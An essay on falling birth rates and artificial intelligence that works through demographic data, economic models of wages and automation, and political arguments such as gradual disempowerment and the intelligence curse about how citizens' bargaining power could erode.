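# Falling birth rates and human bargaining power in an economy run by AI

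## Falling birth rates, AI and what gives citizens leverage

Birth rates have fallen in almost every country since the middle of the twentieth century, and most people now live in places where parents have too few children to replace themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks that used to require human thought, has begun to do some of the work that employers pay people to do. Both changes matter for bargaining power, which is what people can obtain from employers and governments that need their cooperation. A country short of workers has reason to treat each one well, but may have less reason if it has capable machines. No earlier society has experienced both changes at once, and Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, called their arrival together an "amazing coincidence".

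### How far births have fallen

The crude birth rate is the number of births in a year per 100 people (many statistics use 1,000). The world's rate fell by more than half, from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). But the crude rate depends on people's ages as well as their choices. A country with many people in their twenties records many births even if each couple has only one child.

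Demographers avoid this problem by using the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates for each age. They compare it with the replacement level, the rate at which a population without migration keeps its size in the long run. That level is about 2.1 in countries with low mortality. It is above 2 because parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and some girls die before they can become mothers, as Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained to the journalist Derek Thompson in the interview *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. The level is higher where more children die, and *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that it is nearer 2.2 for the world as a whole.

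The world's total fertility rate fell from above five in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, and more than two-thirds of humanity live in countries below replacement. Whether the world as a whole has fallen below replacement is less certain. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, judged that by 2026 it probably had. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that it happened in 2023, give or take one year, and in a later essay, *The Luxury of Children* (2026), he put the date at 2025. Disagreement of this size is unsurprising, because data from parts of sub-Saharan Africa are poor and the world is so close to replacement that a small revision moves the date by a year or two.

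Fertility rates in many countries are far below the replacement level. Aris reported that South Korea's has risen for two years in a row but is still only around 0.8. Singapore's fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. China's is about 0.93, less than half the replacement level. Thompson thinks it may already be lower than Japan's, though births in Japan have fallen for ten years in a row. The United States' rate is about 1.57, down from about 1.9 in 2000. Colombia, a middle-income country, has reached 1.1. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that in 2001, when Colombia's rate was close to 3, he would have guessed 1.7 or 1.8 for 2026.

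Colombia is the more telling case because forecasters had expected poorer countries to keep the world average up. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950 to separate the trend they all share from each country's own. The shared trend peaked in 1978. Of the national trends, 219 point downward and none has levelled off. The two economists found that none of the usual explanations (income, housing costs, childcare, women's education, city life) fits the pattern. They conjecture instead that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

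In much of Africa, women still have four children or more, and Africa's share of the world population will probably rise from 19 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in 2050, according to *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

### The arithmetic of decline

Low fertility compounds as interest does, only downward. If women have F children each and replacement takes 2.1, each generation is F ÷ 2.1 times the size of the one before. A century holds about three and a quarter generations, so, leaving out migration:

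share of the population left after a century = (F ÷ 2.1)^3.25

At a fertility rate of 1.56 children per woman, roughly the American rate, each generation is 74 per cent as large as its parents' generation, and a little under 40 per cent of the population remains after a century. At 0.75, close to the South Korean rate, each generation is 36 per cent as large as the last, and 3.5 per cent of the population remains after a century. The lower rate is about half the higher one but leaves a population one-eleventh the size.

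Modest changes in family life can therefore have a large effect on population. Children come in whole numbers, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out, so fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman if, for example, five women in every ten stop one child sooner. On the formula above, a rate of 1.8 leaves 61 per cent of a population after a century, while 1.3 leaves 21 per cent.

Such numbers are unreliable as forecasts, because over two centuries governments may pay people heavily to have children, and the families that still have many will become a larger part of the population. Fernández-Villaverde gave Thompson the example of Thailand, which at its present fertility rate of 0.8 would go from 63 million people to about 2 million in 200 years, and he called this a "crazy forecast". (The formula alone gives a little over 100,000, so his two million is best taken as a loose figure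 given in conversation.) The formula does show how much future population depends on where fertility settles. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess at about 1 for East Asia, 1.2 for Latin America and 1.5 for northern Europe, and add that AI could change all of this.

### The official projection and its critics

The United Nations (2024), whose projection is in general use, projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The accompanying summary, *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. Within the world total, some countries' populations would fall steeply. China's would drop from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, as AP reported in *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion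 to a peak* (2024).

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the United Nations' population projections are too high. They estimate that the world's population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades sooner and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects. Their best evidence is that the UN has repeatedly overestimated births. Aris reported that recent data for 37 countries showed about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. For South Korea in 2023, the projection was 350,000 births and the actual number was 230,000.

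Much of the disagreement is about whether low fertility rates will recover. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the United Nations' projections with those of a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, fitted to fertility figures up to 2023. In that year, 44 of the 130 countries and territories compared had rates below 1.5 children per woman. The United Nations projects that nine of them will return to 1.5 or more by 2038. The neural network projects that none will, though it also projects a slight rise on average. Because this comparison is between two forecasts, it is weaker evidence than the missing births.

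Fernández-Villaverde also theorizes that an institution that warned of a population bomb for sixty years finds it hard to announce that there is none. He may be right, but he offered Thompson no evidence beyond the history, and he conceded in the same answer that his own projection matches the United Nations' low-fertility scenario. In that scenario, the world population starts to fall in the early 2060s, according to *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026). The disagreement is therefore over which of the official scenarios should be the central one.

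The number of workers matters more for bargaining power than the number of people, and it falls faster. Conversable Economist's *Korea's Low Fertility Rate* (2025) cites a United Nations projection that South Korea's population will shrink by a third by 2070. Its working-age population is projected to shrink by more than half, from 36.3 million in 2024 to 16 million.

### Two different clocks

A population starts to shrink long after its fertility falls below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of a couple with one child and four living parents. The couple has not replaced itself, but the family has still grown, and it will shrink only when the grandparents die. Demographers call this effect momentum. In Japan, fertility fell below replacement in 1974, deaths first outnumbered births in 2005, and the population began to decline in 2012, according to *Replacement Fertility*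 (2024). The decline took 38 years to begin, even though Japan had little immigration to offset the low birth rate.

The AI systems on sale at the end of 2026 write text and software, answer questions across most fields of knowledge, and carry out long chains of tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most use deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. AI can improve a lot in less time than a child takes to reach school age. In a 2026 interview, Thompson said that the technology often failed at basic arithmetic in 2022 but by 2026 was finding security flaws in software better than the best human programmers.

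A newborn takes about twenty years to become a worker, so nearly everyone who will be looking for a first job in 2045 is already alive. Migration aside, the dispute over the United Nations figures barely affects how many of them there will be. Nobody knows what machines will be able to do by then. If they can do less than a government expected and it needs more workers, a rise in births would take two decades to supply them. A firm might be able to reduce its workforce just by signing a new software contract.

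Fernández-Villaverde is hopeful about the combination of falling birth rates and AI. He told Thompson that if computers and robots can do many jobs and the economy grows as a result, ageing countries will find it much easier to pay pensions. But he doubts that AI can replace everything a shrinking place loses, and gave the example of an English village whose pub had closed for lack of people. The pub's regulars mattered a great deal to one another, but that gave them no leverage over a ministry or an employer.

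### What a refusal costs

Bargaining power, or leverage, is what a person or group can obtain from an employer or government because their refusal to cooperate would harm the other side.

Suppose a bakery employs one van driver, and a day without deliveries costs the owner £300. The driver cannot use this to demand an extra £300 a day, because an agency will send a replacement for £40 more than the driver's wage. The threat to leave is therefore worth at most £40 a day. If drivers become scarce and the agency's surcharge rises to £150, the threat is worth up to £150, and the driver has a good chance of a rise. If a company then offers the bakery a self-driving van for £10 a day more than the driver's wage, the threat is worth at most £10, however scarce drivers become.

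Put generally, the most that a worker can gain by threatening to leave is the smallest of three amounts: the loss if nobody does the job, the extra cost of another person, and the extra cost of a machine. A shortage of people raises the cost of another person. Better AI lowers the cost of the machine. Once the machine is the cheapest alternative, a further shortage of people adds nothing to the worker's leverage in that job. (A machine that only helps the driver can have the opposite effect. With software that doubles the deliveries, a missed day costs the bakery more, and if drivers are scarce they can ask for part of the gain.)

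The driver's share of that maximum depends on how much the driver would lose by refusing. Someone with savings and another offer can hold out longer than someone with rent due on Friday. Leverage also depends on how many people refuse. A government loses almost nothing when one citizen refuses something and a great deal when a million do, so leverage over a state nearly always takes coordination, or at least many people making the same choice at once.

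A related term is indispensability, the degree to which an employer or government cannot get the same result without people's cooperation. The bakery's driver was largely indispensable until the self-driving van arrived.

### Work, taxes, soldiers and consent

Governments and firms have needed four things from people, and people can withhold each of them.

Work is the most familiar source of leverage. When a town's bus drivers stay at home for a day, nurses and teachers arrive late, and the council hears about it before noon. Governments also need people to work because the size of the economy depends on it. Fernández-Villaverde explains in Works in Progress' *The Economics of the Baby Bust* that growth in total output equals growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked. In the United States around 2000, those rates were 2 per cent and 1 per cent, so output grew by 3 per cent a year.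 If hours shrink by 1 per cent a year instead, growth falls to 1 per cent.

Taxes also give citizens leverage, because even a state that employs few people needs revenue. A plumber who takes cash and writes no invoice withholds a little money from the treasury. If all plumbers do it, the state has to send inspectors, lower the tax rate or accept the lost revenue.

Armies have needed soldiers in large numbers. A nineteen-year-old who takes a warehouse job instead of enlisting is refusing in a small way, and the army can respond with better pay or a signing bonus. In wartime the state can compel people to serve, but past birth rates limit how many young men it can draft. Ukraine, which had a severe shortage of young people before the Russian invasion, mobilises men up to the age of 60, as a former presidential press secretary noted in Aris.

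Citizens give or withhold consent through their votes and their everyday obedience. Residents who lose their bus route can vote out the councillor who cut it. Most laws work because most people follow them even when no police are present. Motorists who think a new speed limit is absurd can ignore it, and the police cannot stop every car.

When births fall, each remaining worker, taxpayer and recruit becomes harder to replace with another person. Votes are different because a group's influence depends on its share of the electorate, and the young have a smaller share in an ageing country. Votes also differ in that a machine cannot lawfully cast one. It is harder to say whether voting would still give people leverage if governments no longer needed their work, money or military service. That question underlies gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence step by step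 as AI replaces their participation.

Scarcity raises each person's leverage, and the NBER summary describes a study that found higher pay where births had fallen. Machines that can replace people lower that leverage. Which effect is stronger, and does the number of people still matter once a machine can replace a person cheaply?

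## Economic models: when fewer workers earn more and when they do not

Whether fewer workers earn more depends mostly on how easily machines can replace people. Economists study this question with models, which are small sets of equations that represent an economy. A model can show which assumption a prediction depends on, so that readers can judge whether the assumption is likely to hold, but it cannot show what will happen in an economy run by AI.

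### An island short of workers

Imagine an island with 1,000 workers and a fixed stock of capital, meaning the buildings and equipment they use. Its output follows a formula that economists call the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is capital and L is the number of workers. With suitable units, the island produces £60 million a year. Employers compete for workers, so each worker earns the marginal product of labour, the output that would be lost if one worker left. Under this formula, the marginal product is always two-thirds of output per worker, which here is £40,000. Workers receive £40 million in total, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is two-thirds. The owners of capital receive the other £20 million.

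Low birth rates then cut the workforce by 30 per cent, to 700, while the amount of equipment stays the same. Output falls to 0.7^(2/3) of its old level, a drop of about 21 per cent. Each remaining worker has more equipment, so the wage is multiplied by (1 ÷ 0.7)^(1/3), a rise of about 12.6 per cent, to £45,050. The labour share stays at two-thirds because the exponent on L fixes it. The owners' income falls from £20 million to £15.8 million.

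The pay rise lasts only while each worker has more equipment than before. If the owners let equipment wear out until they have 30 per cent less of it too, each worker will have the original amount again and the wage will return to £40,000.

### The same island with machines for hire

Now suppose a rental company offers machines that do a worker's job equally well for £40,000 a year each, and can supply any number. Employers rent 300 machines to replace the 300 workers they have lost, and output returns to £60 million. The wage settles at £40,000, because employers would rent a machine rather than pay a person more, and workers need not accept less when employers can use all 700 of them at that wage. Total pay falls by 30 per cent, in line with the number of workers, and the rental company collects the £12 million that used to go to workers.

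| | 1,000 workers, no machines | 700 workers, no machines | 700 workers, machines at £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | £60 million | £47.3 million | £60 million |
| Wage | £40,000 | £45,050 | £40,000 |
| Total pay | £40 million | £31.5 million | £28 million |
| Labour share | 67% | 67% | 47% |
| Output lost if all workers stop | all of it | all of it | none |

The shortage of workers does not raise wages here because employers can rent machines to do the missing workers' jobs. The wage cannot rise above the machine's rental price. At a rental price of £42,000, the first 136 departures would raise the wage by 5 per cent, to £42,000, and the next 164 would add nothing. At £50,000, nobody would rent a machine, and the wage would rise by the full 12.6 per cent. At £36,000, employers would rent machines even with no shortage of workers, and the wage would fall to £36,000 while output rose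 to £74 million.

The last row of the table matters most for bargaining power. Workers earn £40,000 on both the original island and the island with machines, but a general strike would stop all production on the first and none on the second. Employers on the second island would use the £28 million they saved on wages to rent 700 more machines. Pay is therefore a poor measure of leverage, since two workforces on the same wage can differ completely in how much production they could stop by striking.

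### When machines replace people imperfectly

Most AI is a better substitute for some parts of a job than for others. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to production can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of AI and employers respond by using 2 per cent more AI per worker, the elasticity is 2. For the rental machines it is infinite, because the slightest difference in price would make employers switch entirely to the cheaper option.

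Let the island's employers spend half of their budget for getting work done on people and half on AI, with the price of AI and the amount of other capital fixed. A small fall in the number of workers then has this effect:

rise in the wage for each 1 per cent fall in workers = 1 ÷ (½ × 3 + ½ × elasticity) per cent

The figure of 3 comes from the island without AI, where employers hire 3 per cent more people when the wage falls by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, losing 1 per cent of the workers raises the wage by 0.40 per cent, compared with 0.33 per cent on the island without AI. At an elasticity of 3, the wage rises equally on both islands. At 10, the gain shrinks to 0.15 per cent, and it approaches zero as the elasticity grows further. So when AI is a poor substitute for people, a shortage of workers can raise wages more than it would without AI.

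The same threshold determines whether more AI raises or lowers pay. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, built a model of an ageing economy whose production side closely resembles the island. In the model, more AI raises the wage by increasing output per worker, but also lowers it by taking over some of the work. At Yango's chosen elasticity of 2, a 10 per cent increase in AI raises output by 1.38 per cent. The takeover of work subtracts 1.03 per cent, so the wage rises by 0.35 per cent. Above an elasticity of about 3.03, the second effect is larger and more AI lowers wages. The labour share falls at any elasticity above 1, so between 1 and 3.03 workers earn more while their share of output shrinks.

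Pay has risen before while the labour share of income fell. This is possible because the hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. The American labour share dropped from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered it also raised output. They assume that employers compete, and would expect wages to fall if firms had instead lowered the share by gaining market power.

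Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity between workers and AI. Autor and Kausik put the elasticity between workers and capital of all kinds at 0.92 in the United States and 0.72 across eleven other rich countries, and earlier studies mostly fall between 0.5 and 1.5. Yango relies on similar estimates to call an elasticity above 3 implausible. But Autor and Kausik's data end in 2019 for the United States and by 2021 elsewhere, and the machines in them mostly needed people to run them. A lathe produces nothing without an operator, while some AI systems now finish long tasks alone. The old estimates, though good evidence about machines like lathes, are therefore weak evidence about those AI systems.

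### How a shortage of workers steers invention

The island's machines had a fixed price and design. In practice, a shortage of workers also changes which machines are worth inventing. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, asked when a shortage speeds up technical progress and when it slows it.

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides technology by its effect on the value of an extra worker. Labour-saving technology lowers that value, as the self-driving van did for the bakery's driver. Labour-complementing technology raises it, as the software that doubled the driver's deliveries did. A shortage of workers encourages inventors to improve labour-saving technology, because the labour it replaces has become expensive. It also discourages them from improving labour-complementing technology, because fewer people can use it.

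In both cases the response works against workers, who either face more labour-saving technology or get less of the labour-complementing technology that would have made them more valuable. Acemoglu gives a numerical example, used to study a minimum wage, whose equations also cover a shrinking workforce. The wage starts at 4, and the number of workers then falls by 49 per cent. With unchanged technology the wage would rise to 6.25, but the shortage makes it profitable to shift more tasks from labour to capital. This shift cancels more than half of the gain, so the wage reaches only 5.

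The direction of the result depends on whether better technology is assumed to raise or lower the value of an extra worker. Many standard models build in the answer with little discussion. With a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponents never change, technology always complements labour, so a shortage of workers can only slow progress. In models where machines take over tasks one by one, technology tends to be labour-saving. For technology that makes capital more productive, Acemoglu derives a condition that depends on the elasticity of substitution. Applied to the island, this condition again gives the threshold of 3.

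In 2010, Acemoglu suggested that labour-saving invention might have driven progress in Britain and the United States in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries but might no longer do so in industrial countries. He inferred from the long rise in wages that technology has probably complemented labour on the whole. At that time, employers could not yet buy AI that does a clerk's or a programmer's tasks. If much of the new technology is labour-saving, a shortage of workers will speed up its development, so falling birth rates will help create technology that reduces workers' bargaining power.

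### Wages tied to the cost of computing

The rental price on the island came from nowhere. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives it from the amount of computing that a job requires. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the know-how to do every kind of economically valuable work with computers, including physical work through machines that they control. In each kind of work,

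work done = human labour + (computing ÷ α)

where α is the amount of computing needed to match one person. A high α means that replacing people in that job is possible but expensive.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and moving goods. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and live performance. Suppose that only people deliver goods while computing expands everywhere else. Deliveries soon limit growth, and their price rises until it is profitable to use computers for them. The same happens in every other bottleneck, so in the long run computers do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work.

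From then on, a worker in a bottleneck job is worth the computing that he or she saves. If matching a technician takes ten units of computing, and each unit could produce £5,000 of output elsewhere, the technician earns £50,000. It makes no difference whether the country has a million technicians or a thousand. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would have automated those jobs as well. Total output, in the simplest version of the model, becomes a sum:

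output = A × (computing + computing that would match all human workers)

where A is the value of a unit of computing. Before AGI, computing and people multiplied each other's usefulness. In the sum they merely add up, and as computing grows without limit, the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, and concludes: "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

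In his model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before any automation. To prove this, he imagines that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce as people did in the past. They could earn the old wages there, so in a competitive economy their labor would be worth at least as much outside the zone. So wages stop depending on the number of people, and people lose their importance to the economy even though nobody's pay has to collapse.

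This result depends mostly on two of the model's premises, that computers can do all bottleneck work with a finite amount of computing and that computing keeps growing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) relaxes the first. The paradox is an old observation in robotics that moving about and handling objects are easy for people but take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics takes relatively little. If essential physical jobs need too much computing, people keep them for a long time, and permanently if computing stops growing or no amount of it is enough. Labour then keeps a positive share of income. A shortage of people would still raise pay in those jobs, for the same reason as on the island without machines.

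In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe two similar possibilities. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing each one requires. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, some may always remain that only people can do. If there is a limit, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, automation can eventually cover all of them.

The end state could be distant, judging by Restrepo's estimates. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. All the world's computers would therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while there are more than 8 billion people. Computing capacity would have to grow roughly a hundred-thousandfold, and perhaps ten-millionfold, to equal that of humanity. It grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. But this comparison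 understates what AI can do, because software can often do a job with far less computing than a brain would use.

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo's chapter at the NBER, collects evidence on both sides of this question. Chip performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. But better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. *Discussion* also cites a study of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper in many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

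Thompson and colleagues' objection to Restrepo's optimism about pay matters more here. His proof compares full automation with none, but today's workers already have partial automation and earn more because of it, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they would gain from moving to full automation. Thompson and colleagues add that materials and energy might limit growth, and that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to stop paying workers their marginal product. Wages in Restrepo's model depend on a competitive market, and the model doesn't include politics that could end that competition.

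### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Employers and governments also depend on people for new ideas. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the Stanford University economist Charles Jones argued that if the population shrinks for ever, the flow of new ideas will fall towards zero and living standards will level off, while fewer and fewer people remain to enjoy them. Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, which grows only as fast as people add to it.

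Restrepo uses an equation from the same family of models:

growth rate of technology = research effort ÷ Z^β

Z is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. Suppose β = 1, technology starts out growing at 1 per cent a year, and the number of researchers shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The additions to technology get smaller every year and their sum is finite, so technology approaches twice its starting level but never exceeds it.

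AI systems that do research would remove the limit. If computers can do all the scientific work that progress requires, research effort grows with computing instead of shrinking with the population. In Restrepo's model, technology then grows at the growth rate of computing divided by β. If computing grows at 10 per cent a year and β = 2, technology improves by 5 per cent a year even if the population is falling. Here too, the result holds only if machines can do every essential step of research. If one step still requires people, such as clinical trials on human volunteers, a shrinking population can continue to hold science back.

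In Jones's model, a government that wants growth has a strong reason to want many educated citizens. AI systems that can do research would weaken that reason. Citizens might lose only a little leverage, however, because the government's dependence on future researchers was never easy to bargain with. Nobody can threaten to withhold the discoveries of unborn children the way a bus driver can refuse to drive tomorrow.

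### Fewer workers, fewer new firms

On the island without machines, a shortage of people left the labour share at two-thirds. A smaller inflow of workers can also lower the share with no AI involved, through its effect on the age of firms. Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022), in *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, start from a piece of bookkeeping:

rate of new firms = growth of the labour force − growth of average firm size + rate of closures

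Existing firms can expand only so far, so when many young people look for work, new firms have to open to employ them. When fewer young people arrive, fewer firms open. The average firm then gets older, and because older firms are larger and close less often, they leave even less room for new ones. Growth of the American labour force has slowed by two percentage points since the 1970s, and the yearly rate of new firms fell by about six points between 1978 and 2014. In the model, the direct effect of slower labour force growth accounts for a third of that fall, and the ageing of firms accounts for the rest. Firms more than ten years old rose from about 32 per cent of all firms in 1986 to 48 per cent in 2014.

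Large firms pay out a smaller share of their output as wages. Suppose that young firms pay out 70 per cent and old firms 60 per cent. If old firms' share of national output rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the labour share falls from 65 to 63 per cent, even though no firm has changed the share it pays out. In a working paper, Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2018) attributed the difference to older firms needing fewer overhead staff, such as managers and clerks, relative to their size.

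The strongest evidence for this account is that it fits facts that rival explanations do not. If rising start-up costs had caused the fall in new firms, closures should have fallen by about the same amount, but they fell by less than a third as much. However, the model overpredicts the growth of the average firm, which gained 3.5 workers between 1978 and 2014 rather than the predicted 8.4.

The whole chain depends on firms needing workers to grow. It also affects workers' leverage apart from pay, because a threat to quit is stronger when other firms are hiring. Hopenhayn and colleagues attribute 48 per cent of the decline in the rate of job creation to the ageing of firms. They also stress that large firms can come to dominate without any decline in competition, so the lower labour share need not mean that employers have gained power over workers. AI could break the link between the number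 of young workers and the number of new firms. If a founder can run a company with software and two colleagues, a country with few young workers might still have many start-ups, but they would offer few jobs.

### Whether AI changes the number of births

Most of these models take the number of people as given. But AI could also affect how many children people have, and so how scarce workers become.

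In Yango's model, parents choose how many children to have, and each child takes up a fixed part of their working time. A higher wage lets parents afford more children but also increases the pay they lose for each hour away from work. Better AI raises fertility only marginally in the model. Longer lives have a larger effect in the other direction, because people who expect a long retirement save more and have fewer children. A 1 per cent rise in the chance of surviving into retirement lowers fertility by about 0.2 per cent. Yango reports that AI lowers fertility only if it replaces labour very easily, with an elasticity of substitution above the same threshold at which wages start to fall.

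The model's equations for households suggest a narrower reason for the small rise. With the preferences that Yango assumes, the two effects of a higher wage cancel exactly. What remains is

number of children = constant × (1 + dividends ÷ wage)

as long as life expectancy does not change. Births rise because working-age families own the firms, and their dividends grow faster than their wages when AI improves. A family without shares would have the same number of children as before. On this equation alone births would go on rising even where AI lowered wages, so the reversal that Yango reports does not follow from it. The safest reading is that the effect is small in either direction and depends on who owns the machines. Yango also sets fertility at two children per household to begin with, well above the current American rate, and studies small, temporary improvements in AI. A large and permanent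 loss of jobs is outside the model.

Averages can also hide differences between families. In *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, Adserà (2025) describes four ways AI could widen the gap between people who have the children they want and people who do not. Her paper is a debate essay without a model, and she leaves the overall effect open.

The first is the labour market, where unemployment and insecure contracts tend to lower fertility. Adserà reports that the spread of industrial robots in the United States damaged men's job prospects and made them less likely to marry, and that more births took place outside marriage. If AI favours workers with more education, those with less may postpone children or have fewer. The effect could also differ by sex, because women more often hold jobs that AI can affect, though many of those jobs could also benefit from it. Software that schedules and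 monitors work from home might give parents flexibility or keep them on call all day.

The second is fertility medicine, where AI already helps clinics select embryos and time treatment. Better success rates could make treatment affordable for more couples, or mainly help the wealthy and well educated, who already use it most. Adserà expects the outcome to depend on what public health systems pay for.

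Dating apps are the third. Since 2013, more American couples have met online than in any other way. If recommendation software matches people with similar education even more closely, well-paid couples may delay children and still afford them, while people with insecure work may struggle to find a partner. But couples who met online also share routine housework more equally, which may encourage births in countries where women still do most of it.

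The fourth is information. Social media feeds influence what people believe about the right age to have children and what children cost, but Adserà finds too little research to say whether this raises or lowers birth rates.

AI might also save parents time at home. In one survey, 65 AI researchers in Britain and Japan estimated that within ten years machines could take over, on average, 44 per cent of the time spent on housework but only 28 per cent of the time spent on care.

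## Political arguments: why institutions might stop serving people they do not need

On the island with machines for hire, workers kept their wage of £40,000 but could no longer stop production by striking. Economic models seldom cover how a government would treat people in that position. Since 2025 several authors have argued that governments and firms would gradually stop serving them. They reason from incentives, so their conclusions depend on whether they are right about why institutions serve people now.

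### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call a state or an economy "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. In their view, people keep it aligned explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott, and implicitly because it runs on their work and thought. A ruler with no interest in the public's welfare still needs healthy recruits and engineers who can read, and so has reason to pay for clinics and schools. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

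If AI takes over the work, people's implicit influence fades, because a state that lives on taxes from AI companies gains little from a skilled population. Their explicit influence then weakens too. Strikers can do little harm to an employer whose AI systems can replace them, and a company loses few sales when people without wages boycott it. None of this requires power-seeking AI, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to a quicker rival that does not, and governments face similar pressure from neighbouring countries.

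Governments also depend on their own staff. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police, or the towns they come from, too badly, because its forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. An individual officer can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Judges and officials use discretion too. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may find it too complicated to use without AI help.

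When people lose their leverage in the economy, the state could replace their income, but they would come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Suppose a family earns £40,000 and pays £10,000 of it in tax. AI then replaces the parents at work, and the government pays the family a benefit of £30,000 out of taxes on AI companies. The family can spend as much as before, but it now relies on the treasury for that £30,000, and the treasury no longer needs the £10,000 the family used to pay.

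"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a mild outcome and a severe one. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Even the mild outcome would greatly reduce people's bargaining power.

It is doubtful that institutions will stop serving people just because they have less reason to serve them. Governments already spend heavily on some people whose work they do not need, such as retirees.

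### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can affect who holds power. For example, Silicon Valley firms did their programmers' laundry, which earned the firms little directly but helped keep staff who might have left for a competitor.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than countries with varied economies do. Many such countries are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens. A government with enough oil money can neglect its schools, because educated citizens would add little to its revenue. Drago and Laine think that income from AI would have the same effect, but a stronger one. Oil runs out, so an oil state has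 some reason to develop other industries. It also needs people to run the ministries and guard the palace, work that AI and robots could take over.

Drago and Laine expect the change to begin in large offices. Companies would stop hiring juniors, then lay people off level by level, until a few firms had no human staff. Taxes on wages would disappear along with the wages, and governments would rely on taxing companies instead. Corporate taxes brought in an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If corporate taxes' share of revenue rises towards those levels in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun.

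Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that the government may lose its financial reason to fund schools even if parents still want those teachers. Others object that companies need customers, but a company gains nothing by paying £100 in tax so that people can buy £100 of its goods, because it still has to make the goods. Drago and Laine add that companies could sell to one another and to rich owners pursuing their own projects, such as settling Mars.

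The comparison with oil also weakens Drago and Laine's argument, because oil states differ so much. They name Norway, which had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil, as a country that escaped the resource curse. So a government can get part of its income from oil and still serve its people. If people no longer bring in money, whether a government serves them depends on the other reason Drago and Laine give, which is whether people can still affect who holds power.

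### A country whose strength does not depend on its people

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, University of Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He points out that a country's production, inventions and military power have always depended on the size, health and skill of its population. Human-level AI and humanoid robots could end that dependence. Elites supported public education and healthcare partly because they needed capable workers, and they would no longer have that reason.

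Carvalho thinks feudalism might look humane beside an economy in which the powerful don't need other people. A feudal lord could exploit his peasants, but he needed them, as well as his steward and blacksmith, so he lived among them and owed them protection. Carvalho contrasts him with a modern family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars, pays tax on the profits and employs cooks and gardeners, who also pay tax. If robots became good enough, the family could convert the factory to make robots that do its housework and grow its food. It would then need no customers or staff, and there would be no sales or wages to tax.

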